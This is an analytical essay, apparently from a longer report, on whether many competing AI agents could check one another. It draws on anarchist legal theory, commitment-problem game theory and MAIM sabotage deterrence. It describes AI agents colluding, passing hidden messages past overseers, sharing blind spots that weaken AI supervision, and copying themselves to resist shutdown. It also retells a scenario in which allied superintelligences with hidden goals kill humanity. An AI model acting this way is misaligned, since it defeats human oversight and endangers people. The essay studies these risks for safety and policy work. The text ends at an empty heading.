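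In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a society without a government, in which people pay private companies to protect them. He argued that each area would end up with one dominant protector, even if nobody planned it. The libertarian website Mises Wire outlines his three routes to this outcome. If one company usually wins its disputes, its rivals' customers switch to it, which makes it stronger still. If different companies win in different places, each comes to dominate its own territory. If the companies are evenly matched, they agree on a procedure for appeals to avoid fighting, which puts everyone under a single system of judgement.

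The philosopher John Sanders explains that, in Nozick's account, governments have only the rights that individuals have granted them. The dominant company therefore has no special right to rule, but it differs from other companies because it can enforce its decisions against anyone.

The economist Murray Rothbard objected, in an essay published by Mises Daily, that companies would avoid battles because fighting is expensive and drives customers away. David Friedman makes the same point in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1989) with the example of a stolen television. The owner's company wants to send six men to collect it, and the suspect's company could send eight to stop them. If they fought, both companies would have to pay their staff more for the danger and raise their prices, and a cheaper rival would take their customers. They would do better to let an arbitrator decide.

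Friedman was more worried that the companies would combine and set themselves up as a government. He thought the risk depended on how many companies a country had. Two or three might find a conspiracy practical, but if there were 10,000, the customers of any group that started to behave like a government could hire someone else to protect them. He guessed that the number would be closer to 10,000 than to 3, because police forces serving a million people already seemed to him far too large to be efficient.

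In *Law as a Public Good* (1992), Tyler Cowen argued that the cooperation Friedman relied on to prevent fighting would also let protection companies rule. He calls protection a network industry, in which competitors must work together to have anything to sell. A protection company is useless if other companies ignore its decisions, just as a bank card is useless if other banks won't honour it. The companies could therefore ruin a criminal firm by refusing to deal with it, but they could also ruin an honest newcomer this way for charging less.

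In a later *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Cowen added that the number of bodies with the final say in a dispute matters, not the number of companies. Many police forces and local governments already exist, and they still act together. He argued that if there were too many companies for them to collude, there would also be too many for them to punish outlaws.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in a 1993 critique of Cowen's article, found a gap in this argument. A company needs no encouragement to refuse to deal with thieves, because dealing with them is dangerous. But refusing to deal with an honest newcomer means giving up a profitable trade for the benefit of the whole industry, and each company would prefer to leave that sacrifice to the others. A network might therefore be strong enough to stop violence but too weak to stop competition. An industry can also have several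 networks, as Visa and Mastercard show.

Robin Hanson, in *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000), agreed with much of what Friedman and Caplan had written. But he thought severe collusion would do so much harm that even a small chance of it was enough to put most people off private law. As a compromise, he proposed keeping private law but adding a central government that would only defend the country and break up collusion. A similar authority for AI agents would have to be stronger than any combination it might need to break up, which would make it close to the singleton that the multipolar plan is meant to avoid.

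### Does this carry over to AI agents?

Caplan expected protection companies to form only a weak network. He offered his reasons as preliminary ideas, but they are useful here because most of them seem to point the other way for AI agents:

| What makes a network strong | Protection companies, according to Caplan | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Members deal with many others | Most crime is local, so most dealings are too | Agents can deal with any other agent online |
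| Dealings are small and frequent | Disputes are rare and each is different | Automated agents may make thousands of similar deals a day |
| The network owns something that members need | It mainly coordinates them | It may control computing power or access to models |
| Members can do little outside it | They can still sell patrols and guards | An agent without computing power can do nothing |
| Members can easily spot a defector | Services vary and monitoring is expensive | Logs and code may be open to inspection |

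If these guesses are right, Cowen's argument applies better to AI agents than to the companies he wrote about. A group that controlled most of the world's data centres, for example, could shut down any agent that refused to join it. An agent could still join a competing network instead, as long as each network had its own chips and electricity.

Friedman's argument from numbers also works differently for copies of one model. Suppose each member of a conspiracy has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. A three-member plot has a 97 percent chance of staying secret. With 100 members, the chance falls to 37 percent, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 23,000. But if the members are copies that always reach the same decision, the plot has a 99 percent chance of staying secret whether it has three members or 10,000.

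For this purpose, a million agents that run on models from three developers may be closer to Friedman's 3 than to his 10,000. Friedman also thought that the main obstacle to a military coup is the conscience of the men with guns. Soldiers' consciences differ, so a general can never be sure that everyone will follow him. Copies of a model would all have the same conscience, or all lack one, at least until their experience or instructions made them different.

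Copies of the same model may well become different. Two copies that work for rival companies have different information and orders, and each may try hard to beat the other. The number of models is therefore a cautious, low estimate of the number of independent agents. The true number depends on how far the owners' instructions outweigh what the copies have in common.

Speed also makes it easier for agents to combine. Human conspirators have to find one another, meet and agree on how to divide the gains, which takes longer as their number grows. AI agents could settle such questions in seconds. Friedman expected customers to respond by hiring other protectors, but they might need days to notice that anything was wrong, and the other protectors might run on the same model.

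Possible victims also have some protection because human conspirators can't read one another's minds. In Sonin's model, two agents may decline to rob a third because the weaker of them expects to be robbed next. AI agents might be able to remove this fear. Foresight Institute cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that agents that can inspect each other's source code could cooperate where one would normally expect betrayal. If the stronger agent can prove from its code that it will never turn on the weaker one, the weaker one can safely join the robbery.

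The same kind of proof would help defenders. Members of a defensive coalition could bind themselves to fight for any victim before knowing who it would be, so none could leave the fighting to the others. Verification makes both kinds of coalition easier to form. People are at a disadvantage in either case because they can't offer proofs about their own minds. Foresight Institute warns that AI agents might cooperate better than people for this reason.

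Nobody can yet give such proofs for a large neural network. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and an inspector can't tell by reading them what the network will do in a new situation. An agent could also show its partner one program and run another. Copies of the same model can instead predict one another by each working out what it would do in the others' place, which is easier than a proof but less reliable.

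### Collusion and shared mistakes in experiments

Language models can pass messages that people overlook. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI system giving investment advice had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. It was allowed to talk about the weather, and when someone asked about Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI system inferred the bad news and adjusted its own advice. The experiment shows that agents can communicate this way, but not how often they would do so without a prompt that made it convenient.

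They can also collude without sending messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of AI agents set prices for competing products over many rounds. The agents could see past prices but could not talk, and nobody told them to collude, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues let AI sellers communicate directly, which made them collude more. How much they colluded also varied between models and changed when the sellers were under oversight or pressure from a superior.

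Keeping prices high is much easier than jointly seizing power. Each seller was trying to earn more, as its owner wanted, and only the buyers lost. These results suggest that separate agents can find an arrangement that benefits them all at an outsider's expense, but they don't show that agents would combine against their own owners.

Shared mistakes could have the same effect as a conspiracy, even if no agent intended one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, but the errors of the most accurate models were highly correlated even across developers.

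Such correlations weaken Altman's argument. Suppose there are 1,000 agents and each has a 1 percent chance of turning hostile. If their failures are independent, about ten will turn hostile and the other 990 or so can stop them. If they are identical copies that fail together, there is a 99 percent chance that none turns hostile and a 1 percent chance that all of them do. The expected number of hostile agents is ten in both cases, but if the copies turn hostile, there are no other agents left to stop them.

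Most real cases would lie in between. If the correlation between any two agents' failures is ρ, then the share of n agents that fails varies as much as it would among

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Adding another 9,000 barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. The 20 mutually suspicious sections of the Foresight Institute's active shield would therefore need AI systems that fail for different reasons, and it may not be enough to buy them from different companies. A correlation between wrong answers in a test is not the same as a correlation between betrayals, though, and nobody has measured the second.

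Correlated errors also make it harder for one AI system to supervise another, because a supervisor with the same blind spots may approve behaviour it should catch. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Copies of one model may pass on traits through data that looks meaningless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers alone. After this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different origins, so variety among models helped in this respect at least.

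### Why a balance among the strong may not protect the weak

Even if the strongest agents keep one another in check, the way they do it may harm others. In the 18th century, Poland-Lithuania was a large but weak state between Russia, Prussia and Austria. None of the three wanted another to take the whole country, so their rivalry gave Poland some protection against a single conqueror, but not against all three acting together.

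Around 1770, Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire. Austria feared that Russia would become too strong, and Frederick II of Prussia feared that a war between them would draw him in. He promoted a deal in which all three would take land from Poland, so that none would gain too much relative to the others. In 1772 the three powers took about 30 percent of Poland's territory and a third of its people. The Polish parliament ratified the loss the following year under military pressure.

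Poland tried to protect itself by reforming its government and, in 1790, by signing a defensive alliance with Prussia. When Russia invaded two years later, Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 it joined Russia in taking more Polish land. After a failed uprising, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the rest of the country in 1795. Poland did not become independent again until 1918.

The partitions followed the logic of a balance of power. If three strong agents hold 30 units of strength each and a weak one holds 10, a strong agent that took all 10 would alarm the other two. If each takes a third, their relative strength stays the same and none has a reason to object. The partitioning powers had to bargain over provinces of unequal value, which could have wrecked the deal. AI agents might find it easier to divide computing power or energy into exact shares.

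*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, contains a modern version in one of its two endings. By 2029, the United States and China have both built large arsenals with AI's help, and their AI systems help negotiate what looks like a peace agreement. The two countries' superintelligences have in fact made a deal with each other, which produces Consensus-1, a joint successor whose goals are a compromise between theirs. In 2030, when the growing robot economy needs the land where people live, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

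In this story, the balance of power between the two AI systems holds, and they settle their differences without a war. People lose because the systems negotiating for them have other goals. They don't know this, whereas the Poles knew that the Prussian ambassador represented Prussia.

The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but a story cannot show how likely such a deal is. The deal requires both systems to have hidden goals and to trust each other while they design a successor. If either had been loyal to the people it worked for, it would have had good reason to expose the plan.

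More competitors might make exposure more likely, or they might only add parties to the deal. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from a closer race, in which two American companies are one month behind the leader, rather than three to nine months as in the original. In the online discussion of this scenario, one reader imagines AI systems that mine asteroids under a treaty, while Consensus-1 enforces everyone's ownership rights with a robotic police force. By Cowen's measure, such a world has a single final authority, no matter how many agents trade in it, and people would keep their property only as long as Consensus-1 recognised their claim.

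Drexler is more hopeful about preventing secret deals. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that people can readily prevent collusion among superintelligent systems that only answer questions. For instance, they could ask several differently trained systems the same question, prevent them from communicating, and reward any that finds a fault in another's answer. A system that joined a plot would then have to guess what the others would say. Preventing communication is harder with agents that negotiate treaties or run factories together, because they have to communicate to do their jobs.

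## Would rivals attack, or agree to slow down, before a leader pulls away?

An agent that expects to fall far behind has a reason to act while it is still strong. The leader could promise not to abuse its future power, but the others could not hold it to that promise once it had the power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon described it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell showed in 2006 how a shift in power can lead to war even if neither side is hiding anything.

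### When attacking looks better than waiting

Suppose two sides will divide 100 units next year, but either can start a war before then. The winner takes all 100 units, and each side loses 15 units in the fighting. The declining side would win half the time if it fought now, but only 10 percent of the time next year. If it fought now, it would get an average of 50 − 15 = 35 units.

If the declining side waits, the rising side can expect 90 − 15 = 75 from a war next year, so it won't accept less than 75 in a peaceful division. That leaves the declining side with at most 25, which is less than it can expect from attacking now.

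Each side can expect 35 from fighting now, so both would prefer a deal that gives the rising side 60 and the declining side 40. But next year the rising side could expect 75 from a war, so it would no longer be content with 60. Even if it sincerely promised the declining side 40 today, it would then have a reason to break that promise.

If the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 30 percent, a later war is worth 55 to the rising side, so the declining side could get up to 45 by waiting. Peace is therefore possible but not guaranteed, because the rising side might offer as little as 15, which is all the declining side could expect from a later war.

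War therefore becomes a risk when power shifts by more than the rivals would together lose by fighting. If they would lose 30 units, a fall in power from 50 to 10 percent creates that risk because it shifts 40 units, but a fall from 50 to 30 percent does not because it shifts only 20.

The example assumes that both sides know the odds, that one war settles everything, and that the declining side can do nothing else about the shift. None of this is quite true of AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that planes and missiles are easy to count, but AI capability is not. Two rivals might therefore go to war because each believes it is stronger.

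The damage from fighting may also change over time. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage could win next year with almost no damage to itself and leave the other side with nothing. But if both sides have nuclear weapons, fighting now might be even worse for the other side. If winning were worth 100 and a nuclear war did 150 in damage to each side, an even chance of winning would be worth 50 − 150 = −100.

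The declining side would then look for an option less damaging to itself than war. Suppose it loses 5 units by attempting sabotage and has a 60 percent chance of stopping the leader, after which the two sides divide the 100 units equally. Its expected payoff from sabotage is 0.6 × 50 − 5 = 25 units, which is better than either waiting or fighting.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals disable the project before it is complete. They have reason to do so whether or not they expect the state to keep control of its AI, because a superintelligence controlled by a rival would threaten them and an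 uncontrolled one would threaten everyone. A government that understands this should be deterred from trying.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, without any treaty. They imagine rivals escalating in steps:

| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and break into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Steal the model, make chips fail more often or quietly spoil the training |
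| Open cyberattack | Delete code, or disable a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

They expect that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. Training runs are so unpredictable that a developer may not be able to tell sabotage from bad luck. This makes covert sabotage safer for the attacker but weakens deterrence, because a government that blames bad luck will try again. The threat of sabotage deters only if everyone knows that rivals are willing and able to carry it out.

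The scheme also requires that rivals be able to find out what a project is doing and attack it in some way. Governments must agree on what each step means, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They must also keep large numbers of AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which might not respond to threats. Data centres should be far from cities in case someone does attack them.

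Data centres must also remain vulnerable to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that neither could expect to escape retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that rivals will not fortify data centres. They doubt that fortification would work anyway. Building underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

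Under MAIM, an agent's rivals punish it for becoming too strong, even if it has attacked nobody. This would conflict with most negotiated boundaries, which would forbid breaking into someone's data centre. The parties could resolve this by agreeing on inspections and allowing sabotage only against a project that refused them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest something similar. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, and mention a joint off-switch as a possible later step.

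### Would the threat work?

Several critics doubt it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney gave their April 2025 response the title *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

One difficulty is knowing when to act, because an AI project has no moment as unmistakable as a missile launch. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that nobody knows what a system will be able to do before its developers train it. Rivals that wait for proof may be too late, but acting without it risks attacking harmless projects. If rivals assess 20 large projects over a decade and have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging each one dangerous, there is a 64 percent chance that they will attack at least one without good reason.

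Hendrycks and colleagues answer that inspections could separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. They suggest that AI systems could inspect facilities and report only whether they were following the rules, which would protect commercial and military secrets. They describe this idea as speculative, and both sides would have to trust the inspecting system.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) objects that sabotage cannot stop algorithms and chips from improving, because that progress doesn't depend on any particular data centre. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A system that takes 10,000 chips to train today would then take ten chips in a little over six years at the slowest rate, or in about 20 months at the fastest. Rivals that can watch a 10,000-chip building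 from space could easily miss one with ten chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they don't intend the standoff to last for decades. They want states to use the time to build up inspections, which could still work once AI needs less computing power. Both sides therefore agree that MAIM would be temporary, but 20 months would leave far less time to build up inspections than six years would.

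An attack could also escalate. As AI projects become more valuable, governments will guard them better, and the projects can use their own AI systems to find and fix software flaws. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, missiles will be the only option left. In the earlier example, sabotage was worth 25 to the declining side and nuclear war −100. A 20 percent chance that sabotage would lead to nuclear war would cancel the whole benefit.

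The state with the weaker AI has the strongest reason to use sabotage, but its weaker AI probably also leaves it with weaker cyber capabilities. As the gap widens, it has more to fear and fewer ways to respond without using force. It would have to act while the gap was still small, when the evidence of danger was weakest.

The threat also depends on what governments believe. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction will neither stop their own project for fear of sabotage nor risk a war to sabotage someone else's. Rendall and colleagues expect this disbelief to make preventive war less likely for now. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and in the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear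 programme, although it never did. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that even in a successful standoff, governments would want AI systems that were good at overpowering rivals, and training for this might make the systems more inclined to seek power. They cannot say whether this would outweigh the benefit of the extra time a standoff would give researchers to make AI safe.

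### What if the target has copies in many places?

MAIM is a plan for stopping a system before its training is complete. Sabotage becomes much harder afterwards, and destroying the data centre may achieve little, because a surviving copy of the model could run elsewhere. Barnett notes that an advanced model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest publicly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone.

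A future AI system might also be able to obtain computing power, copy itself to new machines and resist attempts to shut it down, all without human help. Barnett describes a RAND report on extreme ways to stop such a system, including setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere and shutting down the global internet. Even these might fail, for instance because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

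However, a copy that has no chips to run on can't do anything. Suppose an AI system runs on 100 equal sites and its rivals destroy 95 of them. It survives with 5 percent of its computing power. If it can double what remains every month, it will be back to full strength in a little over four months. Its rivals would need more than a single strike, because they would have to find the last five sites in that time or keep destroying new ones.

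Such a system would also be harder to deter. A government may cancel a project if that would save its data centres from attack, but an AI system with copies in a dozen countries might consider the loss of one site minor. If it ran on hacked computers, attacking them would harm their innocent owners, whose governments might retaliate.

The system would be more exposed if it tried to train a stronger successor. As long as training requires thousands of chips in one place, rivals would have a large target to look for. Progress in distributed training, which spreads training across many smaller sites, could remove this weakness too. MAIM is therefore better suited to states competing to build the first superintelligence than to a world in which many AI agents are already at large.

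### Does racing make sense?

A state might accept the risk of being sabotaged if losing the race seemed worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing also imply that the race would be disastrous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. If so, a state that is losing has good reason to attack before the leader finishes. The Foresight Institute also warns of first strikes. Katzke and Futerman add that the attacker might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited.

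They see only three ways for the leader to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, which contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The leader might keep the project secret, which is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might believe they can still win, in which case the leader can't be sure of winning either.

A state that finished the project would still have to control a system capable of defeating a superpower's armed forces. It would then have to stop the people in charge of that system from seizing power at home. If it had an 80 percent chance of getting past each danger (war, loss of control and a domestic takeover), its chance of getting past all three would be 51 percent.

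The argument is weaker if superintelligence is less decisive than its supporters think. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, but winning would also be worth less.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their case with a small game between two states. They give each outcome a score from one state's point of view:

| Outcome | Score according to supporters of racing | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
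| Neither state races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Under the supporters' scores, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race because it risks catastrophe, and the score for racing alone because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

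Even with the revised scores, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion therefore depends on racing making the rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival races with a probability of 30 percent if this state holds back and 80 percent if it races. Taking the scores literally, holding back is worth 2.1 on average and racing only 1.4. But if the rival's probability stayed at 30 percent either way, racing would be worth 2.4. The two options are equally good if racing raises the rival's probability from 30 to 45 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

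It therefore matters whether China is already racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt it, because they find little sign of it in China's public statements or behaviour. They say talk of a race comes mostly from the United States, partly from technology companies with an interest in it. They add that the American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Public behaviour is limited evidence, though, because a state with a secret project would also try to look as if it weren't racing.

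Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race: losing it, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI. Past arms races also carried the first two. The danger of war would be especially great around Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes.

The third risk grows because safety work takes time and a competitor may not wait. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the first atomic test in 1945. Some scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 percent or more, over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

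Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He thinks the United States should build a large lead because it could later use part of that lead to work on safety. A project a year ahead could stop for six months to solve a problem and still be in front. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not attack in the meantime and that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about safety.

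### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it became able to. Such reassurance would not change the shift in power, but it would make rivals less afraid of it.

A public promise is the simplest method, but the leader will keep it only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. If an aggressive government values domination at 100 and would lose 10 from a ruined reputation, rivals can't rely on its promise. A reputation also matters less to a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

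Paying a large sum in advance doesn't help a government show that it is peaceful either. An aggressive government would pay just as readily, since it has even more to gain from not being attacked while it prepares. Rivals must also consider that a peaceful government's intentions could change after an election or once domination is within reach.

Patell and Guest think a penalty that the leader can avoid by behaving well is more promising. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But the chips would have to be worth more to the United States than conquest, and a country with overwhelming power might take them back by force, so the host would have to destroy them as soon as the attack on the rival began.

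The strongest way to reassure rivals would be to make domination impossible. The United States could try to build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would need evidence that no secret system existed without this restriction. Even a system that always refused might help design a successor that didn't. Limits built into the chips might help, but could take several years to develop.

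Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably not satisfy a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. But real governments are not certain, so modest reassurance may be enough. In the first example, fighting now was worth 35 to the declining side. Suppose that side expects 50 if it is left in peace and nothing if the leader dominates it. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, the same chance that the leader would then gain it, and the same chance that the leader would then use it. The overall chance of domination is 51 percent, so waiting is worth about 24 and the declining side attacks. If the leader can reduce the last estimate to 40 percent, waiting is worth about 37 and peace is the better choice.

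### Could they agree to slow down?

The alternative is to limit the shift in power. In the first example, peace became possible when the declining side's chance of winning fell only to 30 percent, rather than to 10, so the two sides didn't need to remain equal.

Barnett describes one form such an agreement could take. States would forbid training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power. They would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they left the factory and restrict research that could make the limit useless. Each state would let the others check that it was complying. People could continue to use existing AI systems that were not catastrophically dangerous.

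Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that an agreement without force behind it would last, because armies want the capabilities it would ban. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They think each state would prefer mutual restraint to racing and would race only if it expected others to, so reliable inspections might be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised scores fall between these views. Under them, a state neither gains nor loses by racing alone, so it might still be tempted to cheat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want strong penalties as well as inspections.

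Barnett warns that governments could lose the ability to make such an agreement work. Most AI computing power is now in a fairly small number of large data centres, and a few factories make almost all advanced chips. If chips spread to many unknown places, or if small groups of chips became enough to train a dangerous system, inspectors would no longer know where to look. Once such a system existed, they would have to watch everyone who could run it. Since nobody knows when it will be too late, Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now, even if they don't yet want to restrict AI.

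Keeping chips in a few monitored places would also create dangers for a multipolar world. Large sites are easy to inspect but easy to attack, and their owners could work together to shut out other agents. Many independent parties would therefore have to share control of the data centres.

AI companies could also slow down without a treaty. In 2026, staff and leaders of several companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace their work. President Trump played down these calls in September. A company that slows down alone soon loses its lead. For example, a company that is three months ahead and pauses for six months ends up three months behind.

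If all the companies slow down by the same factor, the leader keeps the same advantage, because its lead in time and the time capability takes to double both grow by that factor. Followers may therefore suspect that the leader wants a slowdown to protect its position. But a slowdown would also benefit them by giving them more time to notice and respond to dangerous developments. To reduce the gap, the leader would have to slow down more than the others or share what it knew.

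The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. Talks alone can't solve the commitment problem, because an assurance that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of how a government will behave once it is much stronger. Patell and Guest still think diplomacy is useful, because it lets governments negotiate commitments that do require sacrifices, and regular meetings can show whether a rival feels reassured or is considering an attack. Barnett suggests that the two countries could start by telling each other where their large data centres are and what their AI systems can do. Washington and Moscow went much further under the START treaties, accepting intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite their deep distrust.

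Safety research may be the easiest thing to share. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose similarly sharing methods for keeping AI under control, because no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. However, better control wouldn't make a rival's superintelligence less threatening if the rival meant to use it for conquest.

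## Could deterrence or shared vulnerability bind a far stronger agent?

If sabotage and negotiation both fail, the other agents will have to live with one that could defeat all of them together. They might still be able to hurt it or withhold something it needs. They might also have built restrictions into its equipment while they were strong enough to insist.

Deterrence by punishment works when an attack costs the attacker more than it brings in. Let G be what the attacker gains by attacking instead of keeping the peace, L what it loses if the punishment takes effect, and p the probability that it does. The attacker has reason to hold back if

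G < pL.

Suppose an attacker values conquest at 100 and would lose 1,000 if punished. Any probability of punishment above 10 percent is enough to deter it. If backups cut the attacker's loss to 200, the probability must be above 50 percent. If they cut its loss to 80, even certain punishment is too weak, because the attacker would still have a net gain of 20.

### How strength changes the calculation

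The probability of punishment can fall quickly because punishment requires that the victim's weapons survive, its leaders use them, and the weapons get past any defences. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of punishment is 51 percent. If a stronger attacker halves each of those chances to 40 percent, the chance of punishment falls to about 6 percent. With the original gain of 100 and loss of 1,000, the attacker would now expect to gain from attacking.

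An attacker loses less from retaliation if it can replace what the victim destroys, as an AI system with copies in many places can. Such a system is easier to deter if it works for a government, because the victim can still threaten the government's cities.

A strong agent may gain little from taking more resources. If it already owns 10,000 units, taking another 100 adds only 1 percent. But a deterrent can itself give the agent part of its reason to attack, because it may want to get rid of the weapons aimed at it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that the weaker side launches them by accident, causing a loss of 1,000 units to the stronger agent. Over 20 years, disarming the weaker side would save the stronger agent about 180 units on average. Its gain from attacking would then rise from 100 to 280, and the probability of punishment needed to deter it would rise from 10 to 28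 percent.

### The attacker's dilemma

Security specialists often complain that a defender must succeed every time and an attacker only once. The IRA boasted of this advantage in 1984, after its bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher.

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Naci Cankaya argued that societies can reverse this. According to PulseAugur's *AI security discourse explores attacker's dilemma vs. defender's advantage*, a short summary of the post, a world of many independent powers can be stable without a ruler if attackers are likely to be caught, suffer for it, and be stopped before they benefit. Cankaya calls the attackers' position the attacker's dilemma.

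The argument builds on a model from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell studied parties who compute something together without revealing their private data. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that such parties follow the rules or that they will do anything to break them. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, which cheats if it expects to get away with it. Under their protocols, the probability that honest parties detect any attempt to cheat is guaranteed to be at least a certain value, called the deterrence factor.

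In one protocol, the sender gives the recipient several encrypted copies of the same computation. The recipient opens all but one, chosen at random, and uses the unopened copy only if the others are correct. If the sender tampers with one of two copies, the recipient has a 50 percent chance of opening that copy. With ten copies, the chance is 90 percent.

Detection is especially effective against repeated cheating. At a deterrence factor of 50 percent, someone who cheats ten times has about a one in 1,000 chance of never getting caught. Large operations also leave more evidence than small ones. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a scheme for inspecting AI chips in which testers examine one in every 1,000. The chance of finding at least one tampered chip depends on how many there are:

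| Tampered chips | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Random tests would probably expose anyone who tried to build a large secret data centre from tampered chips, but they would probably miss someone who wanted to steal a powerful model, because that may require tampering with only one chip.

If the others also stop the attacker before it benefits, they need much less force to deter it. When detection has a probability d and a detected attacker gains nothing, attacking is unattractive if

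d > G / (G + L).

If a detected attacker forfeits its gain of 100 and also loses 80, a 56 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. In the earlier example with the same numbers, even certain punishment failed because the attacker kept what it had taken.

A victim who catches a cheat must still convince others to act. In Aumann and Lindell's basic model, the victim cannot prove to an outsider that anyone cheated. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model so that the victim receives a certificate it can publish, which nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper predicts that fear of public disgrace or legal action would then make even a small chance of detection enough to deter cheating. Such a certificate could help a coalition agree on who had broken a boundary, at least if the offence took place inside a computer system designed to produce one.

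Aumann and Lindell stress that their guarantee does not rule out successful cheating. A cheater may still get the other side's private data or change the result. It may accept the risk of being caught if the prize is large enough, and the prize would be extremely large for an agent contemplating world domination.

### The case against relying on detection

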